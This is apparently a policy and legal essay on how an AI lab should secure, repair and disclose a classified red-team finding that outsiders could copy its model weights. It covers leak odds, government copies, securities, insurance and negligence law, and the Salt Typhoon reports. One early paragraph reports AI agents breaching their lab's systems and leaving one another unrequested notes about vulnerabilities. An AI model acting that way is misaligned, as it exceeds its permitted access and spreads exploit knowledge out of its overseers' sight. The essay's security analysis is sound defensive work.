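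Keeping AI out of the repair entirely would hamper the engineers, because AI now writes most of the code at leading labs. An AI agent can usually carry out an instruction such as "block these connections" without being given the reason. If the task requires the finding itself, the engineers can run a smaller model on a disconnected machine, check its proposed change, move only that change to the ordinary network, and wipe the machine.

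AI agents may also write lists of weaknesses without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal software repository to leave one another notes about vulnerabilities they had found, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). A lab that restricts access to its red-team report should also search for such notes wherever its agents can write.

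### Fewer copies or a faster repair

The chance of a leak rises with the number of copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999^(copies × months).

| Copies | Time kept | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Six months | 21% |
| 40 | Two months | 7.7% |
| 8 | Six months | 4.7% |
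| 8 | Two months | 1.6% |

The 0.1 per cent is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it, because at such low rates the risk is roughly proportional to the number of copies multiplied by the months the lab keeps them.

Assuming that each copy is lost or stolen independently is optimistic. That is reasonable for accidents such as a lost laptop, but an intruder who breaks into a shared file server can take every copy on it at once. If the lab adds a 1 per cent monthly chance of such a break-in to its estimate, the risk for eight copies kept for two months more than doubles, to 3.5 per cent. Cutting the copies from eight to four would then help only a little, because an intruder needs only one. Moving the findings off the shared server would help more.

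Secrecy also does harm if it slows the repair, as it did by nine days in the invented case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the tension between security and productivity to be acute at their highest levels of protection.

By the same calculation, 16 copies kept for one month carry the same 1.6 per cent risk as eight kept for two. If doubling the number of readers halves the repair time, the lab is better off, because the risk of a leak is unchanged and the weakness is open for half as long. Extra readers who don't speed up the work only add risk. The lab should therefore share the findings readily with engineers who have a task to do, but rarely with executives who only want to be informed.

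Readers also don't each need a copy. Twelve engineers can read one printed page in a meeting room and leave it there, so none of them has a copy to lose. The number of readers still matters, because any of them could talk.

### Whether the government's copy is safer

The agency keeps its own copy of the finding, and the lab can't inspect how the agency stores it. If that copy is on a classified network with no internet connection, an outside hacker would probably find it harder to reach than anything on the lab's ordinary network. The thefts from Microsoft, Mozilla and F5 all involved systems that staff used for everyday engineering.

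A closed network protects much less against insiders. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, an engineer at the agency, had copied from an isolated network. The Williams case shows that contractors are also a risk, so a lab should ask whether any contractor will handle its results.

An unclassified copy held by a civilian department may be no safer than the lab's own. Intruders broke into CISA's chemical-plant system through a flaw in commercial remote-access equipment of a kind many companies also use. Encryption seems to have limited the damage, and a lab should ask the department to encrypt its copy too.

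Government collections are also more tempting to thieves. An agency that has tested five labs holds instructions for reaching five sets of model weights, while a thief who breaks into one lab will normally find instructions for only one. The agency can reduce this danger by keeping each lab's name and network details in a separate file from the description of the weakness. Records law may require it to keep the report for years. That adds little risk if the lab has corrected the mistake, but much more if the secret program still works.

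The classified copy is probably the safer of the two, provided the agency doesn't circulate unclassified versions to other departments. The lab's agreement with the agency should limit that circulation and require the agency to tell the lab within a day if it suspects that somebody has taken a copy, so that the lab's engineers can drop other work and fix the vulnerability. CISA discovered the chemical-plant intrusion in January 2024 and notified the plants in June. At that pace, the hypothetical lab would have learned in August that someone had stolen its finding in March, while its servers were still vulnerable.

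## What the company must, may and may not tell others

Some people outside the repair team may have a right to hear about the weakness, even if the lab keeps its copies of the findings secure. Most of those rights apply only after an actual break-in, and a test the lab agreed to doesn't count as one. But even without a break-in, a lab can get into legal trouble if it knows about a weakness and keeps making statements that the weakness contradicts.

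The agreement suggested earlier allows only named repair staff to be told about the lab's network mistake. It should also let the lab tell its directors, its lawyers and anyone else legally entitled to know.

### Directors

Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, directors must try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks and may not knowingly ignore warnings. A finding that outsiders can copy the model weights is such a warning, so managers should report it to the board.

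Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over this duty. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter government networks. The judge held that directors are not liable for weak oversight of cybersecurity unless they acted in bad faith.

Uncleared directors can see only the tearline, but Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers' reports. That should cover directors who vote to pay for an update because a cleared officer recommends it, though it is uncertain how a court would treat a recommendation whose reasons the directors could not hear.

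### Investors

Since late 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023) defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that jeopardises a company's systems or the information on them. Because the lab authorised the red-team test, the test is not an incident, and neither is a weakness that nobody has used.

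The answer is less clear if the weakness has already exposed something. The SEC treats an accidental exposure of customer data as an incident even without confirmed malicious activity. In the invented case, anyone on the software-testing network could reach the controllers for an unknown period. If the logs show that someone without permission did so, the lab must decide without unreasonable delay whether that was material.

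A company that discovers a real theft can ask the Justice Department to delay the public report. The Attorney General can postpone it by up to 30 days if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by up to another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by up to a final 60. After those 120 days, only the SEC can extend the delay. Asking for a delay doesn't admit that the incident is material, according to SEC staff guidance that KPMG summarises. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper the repair.

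A separate rule bars classified information from company reports (Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*). The matching rule for share offerings, eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, requires the company to show the material to the relevant agency before filing. The company then files the agency's written statement that the information is classified or awaiting a decision, in place of the information itself. If that statement became public, a foreign intelligence service would learn that the lab was withholding something. It is safer to write the disclosure from unclassified facts, so that nothing has to be left out.

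Securities fraud laws are a greater danger to a lab with an unexploited weakness. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule, but half-truths can. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years, though it found no evidence of misuse. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that this could be misleading, because Alphabet had described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

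The Google+ case is only partly comparable to a weakness found in a test, because the Google+ flaw had exposed real data. Still, a lab that knows the servers holding its model weights are open to attack should not publish claims about how well it isolates them. If the finding is classified and the lab can't reveal it to correct such a claim, it can still delete the claim.

The anti-fraud rules also apply to unlisted companies when they raise money or let staff sell shares, and the Attorney General's delay does not suspend them. A lab with a serious open weakness should therefore consider postponing any share sale until the retest. In the invented case, that would have meant waiting 24 days.

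Listed companies must also describe material cybersecurity risks in their annual reports. These reports would seldom need to mention a weakness that the lab has already fixed. The requirement may change, because *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) opened a review of the regulation that contains it, aimed at removing immaterial disclosures.

### State regulators

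California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The test finding is therefore not reportable, and a real theft might not be reportable until it causes such harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a 72-hour deadline.

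The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, is stricter about theft. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days, even if no one has been hurt. An authorized test would not count as a breach under the code either.

California's rules on published statements are more likely to apply to a test finding. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. If the lab's framework promises that only administrators can access the weight servers, the finding shows the promise is false. The lab should fix the servers quickly and, if it can't, change the framework. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity or national security, but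 they must explain the character of each redaction as far as the reason for redacting allows.

### Cloud hosts and suppliers

A lab that rents the servers holding its model weights needs the cloud company's permission before the test, because the lab can't authorise an attack on someone else's equipment. Whether it must share the result afterwards depends on the contract. Many hosting contracts require customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts, but not weaknesses in their own settings. If the fault is in equipment the cloud company manages, the lab has to tell the company anyway, since nobody else can repair it.

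The controllers' manufacturer could urge all its customers to install the January version if it knew that older versions let attackers past the login. The lab generally has no legal duty to tell a supplier about a flaw in the supplier's product, and its two cleared engineers would break the law if they revealed this one. The government has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws to manufacturers, and the lab can ask the agency to submit this one. If the agency refuses, other companies will go on running controllers that the lab knows are unsafe.

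### Customers and insurers

Business customers usually have a contractual right to hear about unauthorised access to their own data, but a test finding seldom triggers that right. Defence contracts can require broader reporting. A standard clause requires contractors to report certain network incidents within 72 hours, including actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system. The test agreement should state that the government does not regard its own test as an incident under the lab's other contracts.

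Customers also send security questionnaires. A lab may decline to answer a question, but it shouldn't deny having a serious open weakness when it has one.

Insurers ask similar questions before they sell or renew a policy, and the lab can lose its cover if it answers falsely. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it required more than a password for administrative logins. The manufacturer soon agreed to the cancellation. An insurer may also ask whether the applicant knows of anything that could lead to a claim. The true answer might depend partly on classified information, so the lab should get wording for its answer from the agency before it signs, or ask the insurer to exclude classified matters from the question.

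### Negligence claims

If a thief copies a model's weights through a security flaw the lab knew about, and somebody then uses the model to cause harm, the victims could sue the lab for negligence. They would have to show that the lab owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries. All three would be hard to prove. Courts often treat a criminal's act as breaking the causal link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury, and many states bar negligence claims for purely financial losses.

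A red-team finding weakens the first of those defences. Courts are more willing to hold a company responsible for a crime it could have foreseen, and a government report showing how to steal the weights makes theft easy to foresee.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The controller update cost the invented lab the equivalent of 400 servers for one day, or about $230,000 if each server holds eight AI chips worth $3 an hour each. If theft of the weights would do $1 billion of harm, the update is worth doing if it has even a 1 in 4,300 chance of preventing a theft. A lab that read the finding and still skipped the update would have trouble showing that it acted reasonably.

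### Privilege over security assessments

In a lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents, including security reports. US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer may still have to testify about whether the testing network could reach the weights.

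The main rulings concern reports that companies commissioned after real breaches.

| Company and year of ruling | Did the court protect the report? | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Mostly | The company ran one investigation for its lawyers and a separate ordinary one |
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | Outside lawyers hired the investigators, and Experian's own response team did not receive the full report |
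| Capital One, 2020 | No | The investigators already had a contract for similar work, and the bank gave the report to about 50 employees and four regulators |
| Clark Hill, 2021 | No | The law firm could not show a separate ordinary investigation, and it had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI |
| Rutter's, 2021 | No | The company wanted to find out whether a breach had happened, not to prepare for a lawsuit |

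These decisions come from trial courts, which don't bind one another, but the best-known ones since 2020 have mostly gone against companies. Judges ask whether the company would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit, and it nearly always would have if engineers use the report to repair servers.

The invented lab has a weaker claim to privilege than any of these companies. A government team wrote the finding for security reasons, and no lawyer commissioned it. The tearline in the lab's safe is therefore almost certainly not privileged, though a judge can restrict who sees it. A memo from the lab's lawyers about whom to notify would probably be privileged, and the lab should keep such advice in a separate document. It should not route the tearline through lawyers to try to protect it, since this would slow the repair and probably fail.

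Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a company doesn't waive any privilege by giving threat indicators to the federal government. While the Act is in force, a lab can therefore send an agency its own account of the weakness and still claim privilege later.

### The telephone companies' assessments

After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, AT&T and Verizon hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to assess the damage. In June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the two carriers for documents to back up their announcement that their networks were secure. Both confirmed that Mandiant's assessments existed but refused to hand them over.

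In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Cantwell then asked Mandiant for all its reports on the intrusions, a list of recommendations the carriers had not fully carried out, and records of what the work had cost. She asked it to separate any classified material and deliver that through the Senate's security office. Mandiant did not provide the documents, apparently because AT&T and Verizon told it not to.

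In February 2026 Cantwell asked Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, to summon the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon. She argued in the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* that the carriers were "either unwilling or unable" to show that their networks were secure, and that 265 million customers were at risk. Cruz's office replied that the committee had already discussed Salt Typhoon at a December hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cantwell claims telecoms blocked release of Salt Typhoon report* reports that Cruz prefers partnership between companies and government to what he called "outdated checklists".

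The carriers have not publicly explained the refusal. AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment to Nextgov/FCW for *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). The only reasons on record come from a separate inquiry by Senator Charles Grassley in late 2024. Verizon told him that the FBI had advised it to avoid disclosing information about the incident, for public safety and national security reasons. AT&T's representatives told his staff that the FBI wanted the company to redirect certain questions from Congress to the bureau. Grassley (2024) called this obstruction by the FBI, because Congress has its own power to investigate.

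That reasoning was stronger in 2024, when the intruders were still inside the networks, than after the carriers announced that the intruders were gone. The carriers may also have had a legal motive. Courts have often held that a company gives up privilege over a document if it gives the document to Congress voluntarily, but not if Congress compels it to. Cantwell could only ask for the documents because she was in the minority. She is likely to become chair next year, when her party takes control, and could then seek a subpoena.

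The public has an interest in the assessments, but releasing them would be dangerous because a list of unfinished repairs would help Salt Typhoon return. Cantwell's arrangement for classified material would have reduced that danger, and the carriers could have proposed something similar for the rest, such as letting cleared committee staff read the reports at Mandiant's offices. A bill that Cruz introduced with Senator Mark Warner in September 2026 would let carriers seek an optional certificate from an independent assessor (The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Congress would then learn whether a carrier had passed, without seeing its list of weaknesses, but a carrier that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

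The government has kept similar secrets. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that CISA withheld it from the public for four years, until it emerged in a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. He is probably too confident, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old signalling system whose weaknesses the report described. One of them did say the hackers had used SS7 for early reconnaissance.

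In *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon*, Leiserson (2025) blames the government for warning too slowly and the companies for networks that intruders could cross too easily. He regrets that members of Congress heard warnings not to "blame the victim". A lab that had suffered a theft would no doubt also ask not to be blamed, and its plea would be more persuasive if it had fixed the weaknesses that earlier tests found.

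### Classified evidence in civil suits

If someone sues the lab, part of its best defence may be classified. For example, the lab might want to prove that the agency recommended an update within seven days and that the lab followed the advice. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges in criminal cases replace classified evidence with unclassified summaries, but no equivalent law covers civil cases. A judge can usually read classified material without a clearance, but the parties' lawyers need both a clearance and the government's agreement that they have a need to know.

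The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. Only the government can claim the privilege, and the department head must personally consider the matter first. The Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The report became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance but revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

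If the government successfully claims the state secrets privilege, the court usually excludes the evidence and the case continues without it. The court may dismiss the case if the plaintiffs can't prove it without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk exposing it. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had arranged flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five.

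A lab can't count on this help, because it can't claim the privilege itself and the government may prefer not to get involved. The lab's witnesses would still be bound by their nondisclosure agreements. The lab's best protection is the unclassified record. The tearline, the agency's approved sentences and the dated tickets would show a jury what the lab was told to do and when it did it, without mentioning the login flaw.

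### Whether a company is better off not knowing

Some lawyers would advise a lab to refuse the test. *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that outside lawyers at two large carriers had instructed staff not to look for signs of the Salt Typhoon hackers. The claim comes from one anonymous person familiar with the response, who did not name the carriers, but the reasoning behind such advice is easy to reconstruct. A company has few duties regarding a weakness it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it has to spend money on repairs, watch what it tells investors and insurers, and keep a document that could be used against it in court. If the finding is classified, the company may also be unable to explain its decisions.

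Ignorance may not protect a company from liability. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have known, so ignorance is no defence if careful companies test their servers. The False Claims Act treats "deliberate ignorance" as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. A lab that declines a test probably doesn't meet that definition, because it has no particular flaw in mind. A company that tells its staff not to look for hackers the FBI has warned about comes much closer to meeting it.

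Legal safe harbours could also answer the argument, but existing ones don't help labs much. Ohio, for example, gives companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence in some lawsuits over stolen personal information, but model weights aren't personal information. To encourage labs to accept government tests, a legislature could bar plaintiffs from using a finding against a lab that fixed the flaw by an agreed deadline.

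The strongest reply is the cost of the theft itself. Suppose an untested lab has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights, which would cost it $1 billion, and testing and repair reduce that chance to 1 per cent. Suppose also that a theft after a warning adds $500 million in legal costs.

| The lab's choice | Cost of test and repair | Expected cost of theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the test | None | $50 million | $50 million |
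| Take the test and make the repair | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Take the test and leave the weakness open | $2 million | $75 million | $77 million |

With these invented figures, refusing the test would be cheaper than taking it and making the repair only if the extra legal costs exceeded $3.5 billion. A lab would be better off not knowing the results only if it wouldn't act on them.

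The result changes if most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. If the lab would lose only $100 million, refusing would cost it $5 million, while testing and repairing would cost $11 million. The lawyers' advice would then be sound for the company but bad for everyone else, which is a good reason for governments to pay for these tests or require them.

### Whom the invented lab should tell

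The table applies if the lab has repaired its servers by 2 April and found no sign of a real intruder. The lab may not tell anyone listed in the table about the login flaw, the secret program or the foreign service unless the agency agrees.

| Who | Does the finding oblige the lab to tell them? | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Yes, in substance | Give them the tearline, the cost of the repair and the retest result |
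| Investors | No, unless silence would make another statement misleading | Correct or delete any such statement, and hold no share sale before the retest |
| California and New York | No | Check that the published safety framework is still true |
| Cloud host, if there is one | Only if the contract requires it or the host must make the repair | Describe the network mistake, but not the login |
| Controllers' manufacturer | No | Ask the agency to consider telling it |
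| Customers | No, unless their contracts cover weaknesses as well as breaches | Answer questionnaires truthfully or decline to answer |
| Insurer | Only if the application or policy asks | Agree wording with the agency before signing |
| Someone suing the lab | Yes, if they make a valid demand for the tearline | Ask the judge to restrict who sees it, and refer demands for classified material to the agency |
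| Congress | Not for a letter, but generally yes for a subpoena | Offer a reading under supervision, and send classified questions to the agency |
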